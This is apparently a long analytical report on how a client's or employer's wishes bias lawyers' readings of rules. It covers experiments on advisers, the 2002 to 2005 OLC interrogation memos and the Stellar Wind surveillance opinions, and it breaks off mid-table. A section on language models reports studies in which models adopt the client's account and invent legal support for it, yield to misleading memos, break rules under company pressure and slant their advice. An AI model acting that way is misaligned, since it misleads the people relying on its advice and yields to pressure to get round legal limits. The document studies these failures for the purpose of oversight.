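The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. An adviser can therefore be sincere and still far from neutral, which is another reason not to judge a legal opinion by whether its author believed it.

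How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Those on a flat fee were also biased, as were the advisers in the other experiment, who all received a flat fee. With 56 advisers spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. But the results suggest that excluding a company's lawyers from a launch bonus would not be enough to make them neutral. Advisers who never met their client were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference may be due to chance.

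### Judges and lawyers who resisted their politics

The best evidence on the other side comes from *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), a study of 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants judged two cases, each involving an ambiguous statute. In the first, people had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the containers belonged to volunteers helping migrants cross the border illegally, and half that they belonged to workers building a border fence. In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, which was described as either supporting or opposing abortion.

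These details were legally irrelevant, but they strongly affected the public's judgements. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% found a violation when migrant aid workers had left the water and 41% when construction workers had. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%.

Across both cases, members of the public were an estimated 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values, with a margin of error of 6 points. The estimate was 12 points (±14) for students, 2 (±14) for lawyers and −5 (±12) for judges. Large majorities of the judges and lawyers agreed on the outcome in each case, whatever their values. When the same judges and lawyers rated the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, they were as divided as everyone else, so their resistance to the influence of their values seems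 to apply only to legal reasoning.

The finding is firmer for judges than for lawyers. The lawyers' answers fit a true bias of five points as well as they fit no bias, and they fit no bias only about twice as well as they fit a bias of ten points. Still, Kahan and colleagues give good reason to doubt that students can stand in for experienced lawyers, so the surveys by Farnsworth and by Furgeson probably overstate how much a practising lawyer's politics affect her reading of a statute.

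### Whether the resistance extends to a client's wishes

Kahan and colleagues attribute their result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained perception that draws lawyers' attention to the legally relevant features of a case. If they are right, situation sense might also keep a client's wishes from swaying lawyers, since those wishes are as irrelevant to the meaning of "debris" as the identity of whoever left the water.

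Kahan's lawyers resisted ideological bias, but this is weak evidence that lawyers would resist bias towards an employer. The lawyers in the experiment had no client and were playing a judge, a role in which everyone expects neutrality. Legal training teaches people to disregard a party's politics, but also to search for whatever helps their own client, so it could weaken the first bias and strengthen the second. The auditors were working within their own expertise and still favoured the company that had supposedly hired them. Their experience, five years on average, made no difference to the results. Kahan's experiment could also have missed a bias the size of the auditors', because eight points would fall within the margin of error for his lawyers, although the two experiments measured different things.

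*HireWatch* (2026), a study of compliance with American employment law, comes closer to testing an employer's pressure on a legal question. It gave human resources professionals a hiring task. Those who saw only a description of the job's duties gave non-compliant answers 1.20% of the time. The rate was 11.63% among those who also received a company policy memo that pushed against compliance, and 1.89% when the memo came with a strong instruction to comply with the law. The groups had only about 40 people each, and none of them had to interpret a disputed text as a lawyer would. But the result suggests that a clear reminder of the law can work where Spamann's reminder to be neutral did not, perhaps because it specifies what to do and not just what attitude to take.

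### Language models as legal interpreters

Lawyers and judges have begun to ask language models what legal texts mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word "landscaping" in an insurance dispute about the installation of an in-ground trampoline. A model's answers can depend on things other than the text, even though it has no salary or career at stake.

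Some of the variation in models' legal answers is random. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) repeatedly asked three models the same 500 questions. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of them, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. All three models are now old. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on insurance contracts with nine versions of each question. It also cites later work in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly steady answers when the wording changed, though they still corresponded poorly to people's judgements. Random variation doesn't itself favour anyone, but a user who wants a permissive reading can keep asking until the model gives one and save only that answer.

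Models also differ in how broadly they usually read rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged compliance with 56 rules. Most leaned towards broad readings on average, but this varied by model and rule. An organisation could therefore get the reading it wants by choosing which model to use.

The user's position can also influence a model's legal judgement. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn legal consultations and compared their advice with court records. Models tended to start from the client's version of events and build legal support for it, sometimes inventing that support. The advice could still look professional and answer all the client's questions. Assigning a model a role, such as defence attorney, carries a related risk. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that the main danger in legal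 work is that the model includes or omits relevant facts to suit its assigned side, which is harder to spot than open agreement with the user.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a legal decision-maker has to be open to persuasion, so changing an answer in response to an argument is not always a fault. They measure how far a model's decision depends on the quality of the advocates, who argue both sides. When a product team asks a model about a limit on the team's own product, the model probably receives arguments from only one side.

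The team may also give the model authoritative-looking material that misleads it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added material of this kind to legal questions. As the amount increased, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8%, and the larger models resisted less than the smaller ones. The models it compared, such as the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, are well below today's strongest, so the trend with size may not hold for more capable models. A general counsel's memo adopting a doubtful reading could have a similar effect on a model that reads it before answering.

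Pressure from an organisation affects some models much more than others. In *HireWatch*, the company memo raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of non-compliance from zero to 63.4%, far above the human figure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) placed twelve models in identical regulatory situations and found compliance rates between 43.5% and 89.5%. A manager's approval of an exception or a board policy that put cost first could lead a model to break the rule. Some models treated a rule as binding however it was phrased, while others obeyed only if it was phrased as a command or if the benefits of obeying outweighed the drawbacks. Models openly rationalised most of their violations, so a reviewer who reads the logs has a fair chance of noticing them.

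A model may also slant its advice towards its own view. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made six models pick a side on questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. All six could argue either side on request with almost no sign of their own position. When a user asked for advice on the same questions, all six leaned towards the side they had picked, though by very different amounts. The study did not test legal interpretation, but it shows that a model can pass the usual test of even-handedness and still give slanted advice.

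One advantage of models over lawyers is that anyone can run the reversal test on them. A reviewer can ask about the same clause in two separate sessions, once for a company that wants to launch and once for a company that wants a reason not to, and compare the answers.

### What carries over to internal counsel

None of these experiments tested practising in-house lawyers on a rule that bound their own employer. The results make it likely that such lawyers lean towards the reading their employer wants, but are a poor guide to how strongly. These lawyers chose their employer, know their colleagues and depend on the company for their careers, which could make the bias larger than in a classroom. But they also have more experience than students, and can damage their reputation or lose their licence over a bad reading, which could reduce the bias.

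The human experiments on interpretation and auditing also used questions that the rules left open, so they do not estimate how often an employer's wishes lead a lawyer to misread a clear text. They leave untested whether a lawyer who concluded that the text forbade a launch would refuse to approve it, which requires courage as well as judgement.

Asking how ordinary readers would understand a text is the most promising wording, but Farnsworth and colleagues tested it on students with opinions about policy, not on lawyers with a client. It might work less well for a lawyer who knows which answer her managers hope for, since she could attribute that answer to the ordinary reader too.

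An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give in-house lawyers the 24-hour rule and a description of the restart script, then tell half of them that their company wants the five-day job to go ahead and the other half that it wants grounds to cancel it. Comparing how many lawyers in each group call the job a single run would measure the bias directly.

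## The interrogation memos: narrowing what a prohibition means

The federal torture statute, which Congress passed in 1994, makes it a crime for officials to commit torture outside the United States. It defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in the official's custody. On August 1, 2002, OLC issued two memos on this definition. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) explained OLC's interpretation of the statute to the White House. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) told the CIA that ten techniques were lawful, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning.

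Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed both documents, and his deputy John Yoo was the main drafter of the first. Congress had not weakened the statute, but CIA officers could now do something that an American court had called torture.

### What the CIA wanted from the lawyers

In March 2002 Pakistani and American agents captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be a senior leader of al-Qaeda. By July the agency wanted to use harsher methods on him. CIA lawyers drafted a letter that month asking the Attorney General for "a formal declination of prosecution, in advance", according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report on the CIA's interrogation programme. The lawyers acknowledged that the torture statute would prohibit the methods unless a defence of necessity or self-defence applied. The committee found no record that the letter reached the Attorney General, but the agency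 raised the idea at a meeting in mid-July and the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division refused.

An OLC opinion offered much of the same protection, since the department could hardly prosecute an officer for following its own interpretation. OLC approved the techniques orally on July 24 and 26, then put that advice in writing a week later in the memo to the CIA. According to doc.surf's *Torture memos*, Yoo told an interviewer in 2007 that "there was an urgency to decide" because Abu Zubaydah might know of coming attacks.

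The White House was also worried about foreign prosecutors, so it asked whether interrogations that complied with the statute could still violate the Convention against Torture, which the statute implements, or lead to charges at the International Criminal Court. Writing for the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) on the same August day, Yoo answered no to both questions but warned that nobody could control a "rogue prosecutor or judge".

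### "Severe pain" and the health-benefits statutes

The torture statute does not define "severe". OLC began with dictionaries, which described severe pain as hard to endure, and it could have stopped there. Instead it searched other federal laws for the phrase "severe pain" and found it in statutes on health benefits, which mention it as a possible symptom of a medical emergency. Under those statutes, a condition is an emergency if a sensible layperson would expect that, without prompt treatment, it would seriously endanger the patient's health, seriously impair bodily functions or cause serious organ dysfunction. OLC inferred that pain is severe only at the level that would ordinarily accompany "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions".

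This gets the health statutes backwards. They treat severe pain as a warning that a patient may lose an organ without treatment, and they do not require the pain to be as intense as that of organ loss. A kidney stone can cause severe pain while both kidneys keep working, and some organ failure hurts very little. OLC's paraphrase also raised the threshold by adding death, which the quoted passage does not mention, and by changing "serious" impairment to "permanent" impairment.

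Three other choices narrowed the definition further:

- OLC treated "pain or suffering" as a single concept, so that an act causing no severe physical pain could hardly cause severe physical suffering.
- The statute defines severe mental pain as "prolonged mental harm" resulting from certain acts, such as a threat of imminent death. OLC said that such harm should last for "months or even years".
- The Reagan administration had proposed limiting torture under the treaty to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics objected that this set the threshold too high, and the Senate approved the treaty without it. OLC nevertheless concluded that the rejected wording meant much the same as "severe".

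OLC had good authority for part of its argument. The treaty distinguishes torture from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and the Senate committee that reviewed it described torture as an extreme practice. But an act can be extreme without causing the kind of pain that accompanies organ failure.

### An interrogator who wants information

OLC read "specifically intended" to mean that severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective". An interrogator who knew that his methods would cause severe pain, but whose aim was to get information, would lack the required intent. Interrogators usually want information, so this reading could excuse most of the people the statute was likely to reach. OLC softened it by noting that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. But it added that an honest belief that no such harm would follow was a complete defence, even if the belief was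 unreasonable.

The law was less settled than this account implied. The criminal-law scholar Wayne LaFave explains in a standard treatise that, on the traditional view, people intend a result if they know it is practically certain to follow from their actions, whether or not they want it. In 1979, a federal appeals court went further and accepted reasonable foreseeability as enough. OLC mentioned neither view in 2002, although it relied on an earlier edition of LaFave's treatise to discuss possible defences.

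It also explained how an interrogator could show good faith, by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts and reviewing past experience. The memo to the CIA, issued the same day, recorded that the agency had done all three.

### The President's power to override the statute

Next, OLC argued that even if a method was torture under the statute, the statute could not apply to interrogations that the President ordered in wartime. It relied partly on the principle that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts when another reasonable reading is available. OLC therefore read the statute as not covering interrogations under the President's authority as Commander in Chief. But the statute applies only to people acting with official authority outside the country, so an exception for officials who interrogate wartime prisoners for the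 President removes one of the main groups it could cover.

OLC also claimed more broadly that "any effort by Congress to regulate the interrogation of battlefield combatants" would violate the Constitution. It did not cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between the President and Congress, in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, who had approved the destroyers deal as Attorney General, wrote in a separate opinion in that case that presidential power is "at its lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress. OLC also did not discuss the clauses of the Constitution that let Congress make rules for the armed forces and concerning captures. To show that it had "consistently held" that Congress could not control the conduct of a war, it cited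 three of its own memos, two of which were less than a year old.

### Necessity and self-defence

Finally, OLC suggested defences for an interrogator who was prosecuted. The necessity defence excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm, and OLC argued that any harm to a prisoner "would pale to insignificance" beside a terrorist attack that killed thousands. It did not mention that in 2001 the Supreme Court had left open whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not written into law.

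The Convention against Torture also says that no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. Because Congress left that sentence out of the statute, OLC concluded that Congress had allowed the defence. Yet to support its narrow definition of torture, OLC had insisted that Congress meant to follow the treaty.

OLC also cited a 1999 decision in which Israel's Supreme Court accepted that interrogators might sometimes plead necessity at trial. But the court held in the same decision that the possibility of this defence could not authorise physical methods in advance, which was how the CIA wanted to use it.

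Self-defence was harder to apply, because a prisoner in a cell is not attacking anyone. OLC acknowledged this but argued that a terrorist who had helped plan an attack shared the blame for it, so interrogators could hurt him to stop it. It credited this view to "leading scholarly commentators" and cited an article by one of them, Michael Moore.

### Approval on facts supplied by the CIA

The memo to the CIA applied these standards to the ten techniques, which also included slapping, slamming the prisoner against a flexible wall, confinement in a box and sleep deprivation. The Office of Legal Counsel said that its advice rested on facts from the agency and might not hold if those facts changed. The CIA had told it, for example, that:

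- the interrogation team was "certain" that Abu Zubaydah was withholding information
- interrogators would not repeat the techniques substantially, because they lose their effect
- no session of waterboarding was likely to last more than 20 minutes
- he would spend at most 18 hours at a time in the larger box and two in the smaller one
- medical staff would stop the procedures if necessary to prevent severe harm.

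Much of the evidence about safety came from SERE, a programme that trains American military personnel to resist interrogation. Of 26,829 Air Force students trained between 1992 and 2001, only 0.14% left for psychological reasons. But the Air Force official who supplied this figure had no experience with waterboarding. For that technique, the CIA relied on Navy training and on staff who reported no lasting harm among trainees. Those trainees knew that their instructors would stop, which put them in a very different position from a prisoner who believed that his captors might kill him.

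The SERE evidence was crucial to the approval. OLC accepted that waterboarding amounted to a threat of imminent death, one of the acts that can make mental suffering torture. It approved the technique because it expected no prolonged mental harm, and it based that expectation on information from the agency that wanted to use waterboarding. OLC also concluded that waterboarding caused no physical pain and, because it treated pain and suffering as a single concept, no severe physical suffering either.

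### How practice departed from those facts

The CIA Office of Inspector General (2004) reviewed 92 videotapes of interrogations and found that interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. They waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, 183 times in March 2003. These figures count each application of water, and one session could include several. Interrogators also poured on large volumes of water, whereas OLC had approved a controlled application to a cloth. One of the psychologists involved said the CIA's version differed from the training version because it was "for real". The agency's medical office told the inspectors that the training experience was so different that it was almost irrelevant.

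According to the 2014 Senate report, Abu Zubaydah spent 266 hours in the larger confinement box and 29 hours in the smaller one during 20 days in August 2002. The report found that the CIA detained at least 119 people and used its harsher techniques on at least 39 of them. It also disputes the premise of the approval, finding that the interrogation team had not been certain that Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks. The agency had described him to OLC as the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda, but later concluded that he was not a member. The CIA contested much of the report, especially its conclusion that the techniques had not produced valuable intelligence.

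Under the memo's own terms, the CIA should have gone back to OLC for a new analysis because of these departures. Instead, according to a CIA record of a White House meeting in July 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft confirmed that his department approved of repeated waterboarding. The condition that the advice was "limited to these facts" had little effect, because the CIA controlled the facts and had no reason to report that the approval had lapsed, and senior officials were willing to extend it.

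### The authors' defence

Bybee's lawyers replied to a Justice Department ethics inquiry in *Response to OPR's Draft Report* (2009). They argued that he had taken reasonable positions on unsettled questions, that later OLC opinions treated severe pain similarly, and that Congress later endorsed his definition. They also said that the memo's section on presidential power concerned only interrogations the President had ordered, and that it relied on earlier OLC opinions it did not need to repeat.

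Yoo explained the omission of *Youngstown* in his 2006 book *War by Other Means*. He wrote that OLC, under presidents of both parties, had considered Jackson's opinion inapplicable to the President's conduct of foreign affairs and national security.

Some of this defence is persuasive. No court had ruled on the lower limit of "severe pain" under the statute, and the lawyers feared another attack within months. But a later Congress's endorsement is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1994. Yoo's argument about *Youngstown* may justify rejecting Jackson's view, but it doesn't explain why the opinion never mentioned that view. The White House Counsel could not judge how risky the advice was without knowing that the best-known authority went against it. Critics will find the similarity to later opinions the most awkward part of the defence, because those opinions did reach the same result.

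### Withdrawal, replacement and the 2005 opinions

The interpretation spread while it was still secret. OLC repeated its arguments about necessity and self-defence in a March 2003 opinion for the Pentagon, which the Justice Department (2009) has since released. The Pentagon working group, which had orders to follow OLC, copied substantial parts of the August 2002 opinion into its draft report.

The August opinion leaked in June 2004, soon after the public learned that American soldiers had abused prisoners in Iraq. By then, according to Oxford University Press, Bybee was a federal judge, Yoo had returned to teaching and President Bush was campaigning for re-election. Alberto Gonzales, the White House Counsel who had received the opinion, told reporters that some of its discussion was "irrelevant and unnecessary to support any action taken by the President". Goldsmith, then head of OLC, withdrew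 the opinion.

He did not withdraw the memo to the CIA. That memo was still secret, so the public could not press him to withdraw it. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained a heavily censored copy only in July 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New ’02 torture memo disclosed*. In August 2004, two months after the withdrawal, OLC again advised the CIA that waterboarding would be lawful, this time if limited to two sessions a day on no more than 15 days in a month.

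On December 30, Goldsmith's successor, Daniel Levin, published a replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). It began by calling torture "abhorrent" and rejected the comparison with organ failure, pointing out that the health statutes do not define severe pain. But in a footnote Levin wrote that he had reviewed OLC's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards, so the techniques remained lawful in OLC's view.

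The corrections made so little difference because the approval of waterboarding did not depend on the errors that had attracted the most criticism:

| Element | August 2002 | December 2004 | Why the approval could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe physical pain | Comparable to the pain of organ failure or death | No such comparison | OLC had found that waterboarding caused no physical pain |
| Severe physical suffering | Not distinct from severe pain | Distinct, but must persist for some time | Each application of water was brief |
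| Prolonged mental harm | Months or even years | Some lasting duration, with no fixed minimum | The CIA reported no lasting harm among trainees |
| Specific intent | Severe pain must be the precise objective | No exact definition, but good faith after a reasonable investigation probably rules it out | The CIA had consulted experts |

Levin dropped the sections on presidential power and defences as "unnecessary". He did not say they were wrong, so a later administration could still have used their arguments.

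In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who then led OLC, signed three more opinions. Common Dreams (2009) describes them as spelling out the premise of the 2002 advice more clearly. In one, *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2005), he accepted Levin's opinion as controlling and approved 13 techniques one by one, still including waterboarding but with tighter limits and more medical supervision. Bradbury acknowledged the Inspector General's findings about waterboarding's earlier use, but concluded that its physical effects were too brief to count as severe suffering. In the other two, he approved combinations of techniques and found that the programme did not violate the treaty's separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

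Better reasoning therefore added safeguards but left the permission unchanged. The CIA still supplied the facts and wanted the programme to continue. A reversal would also have implied that officers who had relied on OLC's earlier advice had committed crimes, so the new lawyers had a reason to keep the conclusion even as they corrected the argument for it.

In January 2009, the Office of Legal Counsel rejected its earlier claim that Congress could not legislate on the detention and interrogation of prisoners. In 2015, Congress limited interrogators to a list of permitted techniques.

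### Features that an AI limit could share

"Severe" is a word of degree, and many AI limits depend on similar words, such as "material", "significant" or "consequential". A lawyer who needs a high threshold can look for one in an unrelated text. In the invented case of the refund agent, she might find a statute on automated lending and housing decisions that uses "consequential" for decisions about a person's home or livelihood. If she read the company's policy that way, almost no refund would need human approval. The borrowed definition would look like careful research, as the health statutes did, although its drafters wrote it for a different problem.

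The organisation that wants to act may also control the facts its lawyers rely on. An AI developer usually runs many of the tests that show whether a model has reached a capability level, and its engineers tell the lawyers how they will supervise it. Suppose the lawyers approve an agent because the engineers say it will run for a few hours at a time and someone will read its logs. If it later runs for weeks and nobody reads them, the approval no longer covers what the company is doing. But managers may go on citing it unless someone outside the project is responsible for checking the agent's use against the facts in the approval.

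An organisation can also keep in reserve an argument for overriding a prohibition. In 2002 OLC compared regulating interrogations to dictating "strategic or tactical decisions on the battlefield", which it assumed Congress could not do. By that reasoning, a statute requiring human approval before an AI weapon fires would also be unconstitutional. Companies cannot claim the powers of a Commander in Chief, but their lawyers might find an implied exception for emergencies, such as a cyberattack that only an unsupervised agent could stop in time. They could keep that argument private, as OLC did with its 2002 opinion until it leaked almost two years later.

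## The surveillance opinions: widening what an authorisation permits

American law forbids torture outright, so OLC approved the interrogations by reading the prohibition narrowly. Surveillance law instead forbids the government to listen in unless a statute or a court order authorises it, so lawyers who want more surveillance look for an authorisation they can read broadly.

The main statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it conducts electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress made violations a felony and wrote that FISA and the criminal wiretap laws "shall be the exclusive means" of such surveillance.

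After the September 11 attacks, the White House asked Michael Hayden, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether the agency could do more against terrorism. He replied that it could not under its existing authority. On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorised it to do more. Under the resulting programme, Stellar Wind, the NSA intercepted the content of calls and emails when one party seemed to belong to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected phone records and internet metadata in bulk. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

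### A statute that "purports" to be exclusive

OLC's first opinion on the programme came four weeks after the programme began. Yoo (2001), in *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists*, admitted that Stellar Wind could not satisfy FISA, which requires the government to identify its target. He nevertheless found it lawful, in four steps:

1. The President has a constitutional power to order searches without a warrant to protect national security.
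2. Congress cannot take that power away. FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" of surveillance, but it would be unconstitutional if it bound the President.
3. Lawyers should avoid this conflict by reading FISA as not binding the President, since Congress had made no clear statement that it wanted to restrict him.
4. FISA is therefore only a "safe harbor". Surveillance with a court order is presumptively reasonable, but surveillance without one is also lawful if it meets the Fourth Amendment's test of reasonableness.

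The first step had respectable support, since several appeals courts had accepted such a power over foreign intelligence, mostly before FISA. In 2002 the court that hears FISA appeals took the power for granted and added that FISA could not encroach on it, although the court did not need to settle this point to decide the case.

The third step is much weaker. Few statements could be clearer than "exclusive means". FISA also lets the President conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which would be pointless if the President could already do so indefinitely. Yoo did not mention this provision. He also left out *Youngstown*, as he did again in the interrogation opinion. In January 2009 Bradbury, then head of OLC, wrote that the claim that FISA lacked a clear statement was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

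Yoo also had to address Executive Order 12333, a published presidential order that restricts intelligence agencies. He argued that it did not forbid the programme, because Americans who communicate with terrorists are not engaged in purely "domestic" activities. He also argued that a President who departs from an executive order has merely waived it and need not make the waiver public. On this view, people outside the government cannot tell from a published order whether it still applies. A President could presumably waive a directive on autonomous weapons in the same way.

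The fourth step made the programme's legality depend on the terrorist threat, which OLC reassessed at each renewal, about every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, describes how officials prepared the evidence. CIA analysts, who at first did not know the purpose of their work, wrote an assessment of the threat. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, first supplied by a senior White House official, about terrorists' ability and intention to attack again. If CIA lawyers thought the case for renewal was too weak, they asked the analysts for revisions or more information about threats. Staff came to call the documents "scary memos", and no CIA director ever refused to sign one. The analysts who later took over this work told investigators that the evidence of a threat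 was overwhelming. Even so, a programme is unlikely to end if officials respond to a weak case for renewal by looking for more evidence of danger.

### How few lawyers could see the opinion

Yoo noted in the opinion that it had not gone through OLC's usual editing and review. For the programme's first year and a half, he was the only OLC lawyer who knew about it. Bybee, his superior, learned of Yoo's role from the press. Attorney General Ashcroft certified the programme's legality on the day he first heard of it, and the White House refused his request to bring in his deputy and his chief of staff.

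The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinion either. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), the agency's general counsel asked to see it, and David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, read him only "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. Another NSA lawyer was content not to see it because his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable". The NSA thus relied on the Justice Department, where one lawyer did the review.

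The presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was the only person at the surveillance court who knew about the programme. After meeting her, Yoo (2002) gave her much the same reasoning in a letter. She was not ruling on the programme, but she later refused to sign applications for ordinary FISA orders if the applications contained information from it.

### The confrontation of March 2004

Yoo left the department in May 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over his work on the programme, noticed the missing wartime provision and visited the NSA three times to learn what the agency was doing. He found that Yoo had described some of the activities inaccurately. Goldsmith, whom Yoo had recommended to head OLC, joined Philbin in November after taking that job. Goldsmith was only the fifth Justice Department official outside the FBI to learn of the programme. He later said that 99 out of 100 lawyers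 in Philbin's position would simply have relied on the earlier opinions.

The two men were trying to give the programme a sounder legal basis, and on Goldsmith's advice Ashcroft renewed his certification in December and January. They also used a looser test than usual. James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, explained that OLC gives its best view of the law when the government is planning an action, but asks only whether reasonable arguments support an action already under way. Goldsmith said that OLC was almost never asked about a programme already running, because the pressure "to say 'yes' to the President" would lower the standard. A company's lawyers would face similar pressure if managers consulted them about an AI agent only after customers had come to depend on it.

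Even under the looser test, the lawyers could not find a legal basis for part of the programme. Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft* identifies that part as the bulk collection of internet metadata. On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft agreed with Comey that the programme needed changes. Hours later Ashcroft entered hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey took over his powers. The existing authorisation was due to expire on March 11.

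On March 5 Gonzales, the White House Counsel, asked OLC for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions and concluded that they did not, because Yoo had not accurately described what the NSA was doing. They told Gonzales and Addington the next day that some activities had to stop. The White House disagreed, and on March 9 Gonzales proposed a 30-day extension, which Goldsmith refused to recommend. Vice President Cheney warned Comey that his refusal would put thousands of lives at risk.

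On March 10 the White House briefed congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales recalled a consensus that the programme should continue, but three of the leaders later denied this. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the President's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's bedside with the new authorisation for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had hurried there and arrived before them. Ashcroft restated the legal objections, said he was not the Attorney General at the moment and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

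The next morning the President renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales certifying its legality in place of the Attorney General. The new text asserted that the President's powers as Commander in Chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA, and that the Attorney General had previously approved the same activities. Ashcroft complained that this was "inappropriate", because he had given those approvals under a false impression of what the NSA was doing.

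Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, each drafted a resignation letter. On March 12 Comey and Mueller separately told the President of their objections. Mueller added that a presidential order alone could not assure him that the FBI was acting lawfully. But Comey did not tell the FBI to stop cooperating. Goldsmith had advised him that the President had determined the programme to be lawful and that this determination bound the whole executive branch. When Comey repeated his objections in writing on March 16, Gonzales replied that the President had "addressed definitively" the interpretation of the law.

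A day later, on March 19, the President gave way and withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. The NSA stopped collecting it on March 26. Gonzales later denied that the threatened resignations were the reason, but he cited executive privilege and would not say what was.

### What resumed under a new legal theory

The halt lasted less than four months. According to a leaked draft by the NSA's inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), the Justice Department and the NSA "immediately began efforts to recreate this authority" through the surveillance court. EFF, a digital rights group, dates the court's first order to July 14, 2004. The other two parts of Stellar Wind continued and later received new legal bases too.

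| Part of Stellar Wind | Basis in 2001 | Later basis |
|---|---|---|
| Content of international calls and emails | The President's constitutional powers | Congress's 2001 resolution on military force (from May 2004), court orders (from 2007), then new statutes |
| Bulk internet metadata | The President's constitutional powers | A court order (from July 2004) |
| Bulk phone records | The President's constitutional powers | A court order under Section 215 (from May 2006) |

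In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004), Goldsmith supplied the new basis for intercepting content. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Goldsmith argued that this included intercepting the enemy's messages, as Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt had done in the world wars. He also addressed the provision that Yoo had omitted, writing that Congress had meant the 15 days to give it time to pass wartime legislation, and that the resolution was such legislation. But the resolution does not mention surveillance, and when Congress amended FISA a few weeks later, it kept the requirement of a court order.

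Goldsmith's opinion was better reasoned than Yoo's and relied more on Congress. But he kept a narrower version of Yoo's constitutional argument as a fallback, concluding that FISA would be unconstitutional if it prevented targeted surveillance of the enemy in wartime. *Closely Held Contrivances* (2021), by the watchdog group POGO, compares this opinion with the revised interrogation memos. In both cases, new lawyers dropped the most extreme claims but approved almost all of the same conduct.

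The confrontation shows that internal lawyers can stop something a President wants, at least if they are senior, act together and are ready to resign. Their resistance also led to safeguards. According to The Week's *How the NSA won its war*, collection of internet metadata resumed only with additional filtering and limits on who could see the data. A judge could now question the agency and hear about violations. But the NSA could again collect the data in bulk, and the public still did not know about the program.

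### How every phone record became "relevant"

The court's 2004 order on internet metadata relied on a provision of FISA about devices that record the numbers a phone dials. The provision allowed the government to obtain information "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly accepted that this could include metadata in bulk. Two years later the government applied the same idea to phone records.

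Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the FBI to ask the surveillance court to order businesses to hand over records. In March 2006 Congress tightened it by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". In May the court, at the government's request, ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of essentially all their customers' calls every day.

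The government argued that terrorists' calls were somewhere among those records, but that the NSA could not tell which calls mattered until it had identified a suspicious number. It might then need to trace that number's contacts over several years and across phone companies. The government concluded that the whole collection was relevant because the search would work only on a complete collection.

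A hypothetical example illustrates how this changes the word's meaning. The NSA reported using fewer than 300 phone numbers as starting points for its searches in 2012, when its analysts could follow a chain of contacts three steps from each one. Suppose there are 300 suspects, each phone makes or receives ten calls a day, each with a different person, and the companies record a billion calls a day.

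| Records treated as relevant | With 300 suspects | With one suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The suspects' own calls | 3,000 | 10 |
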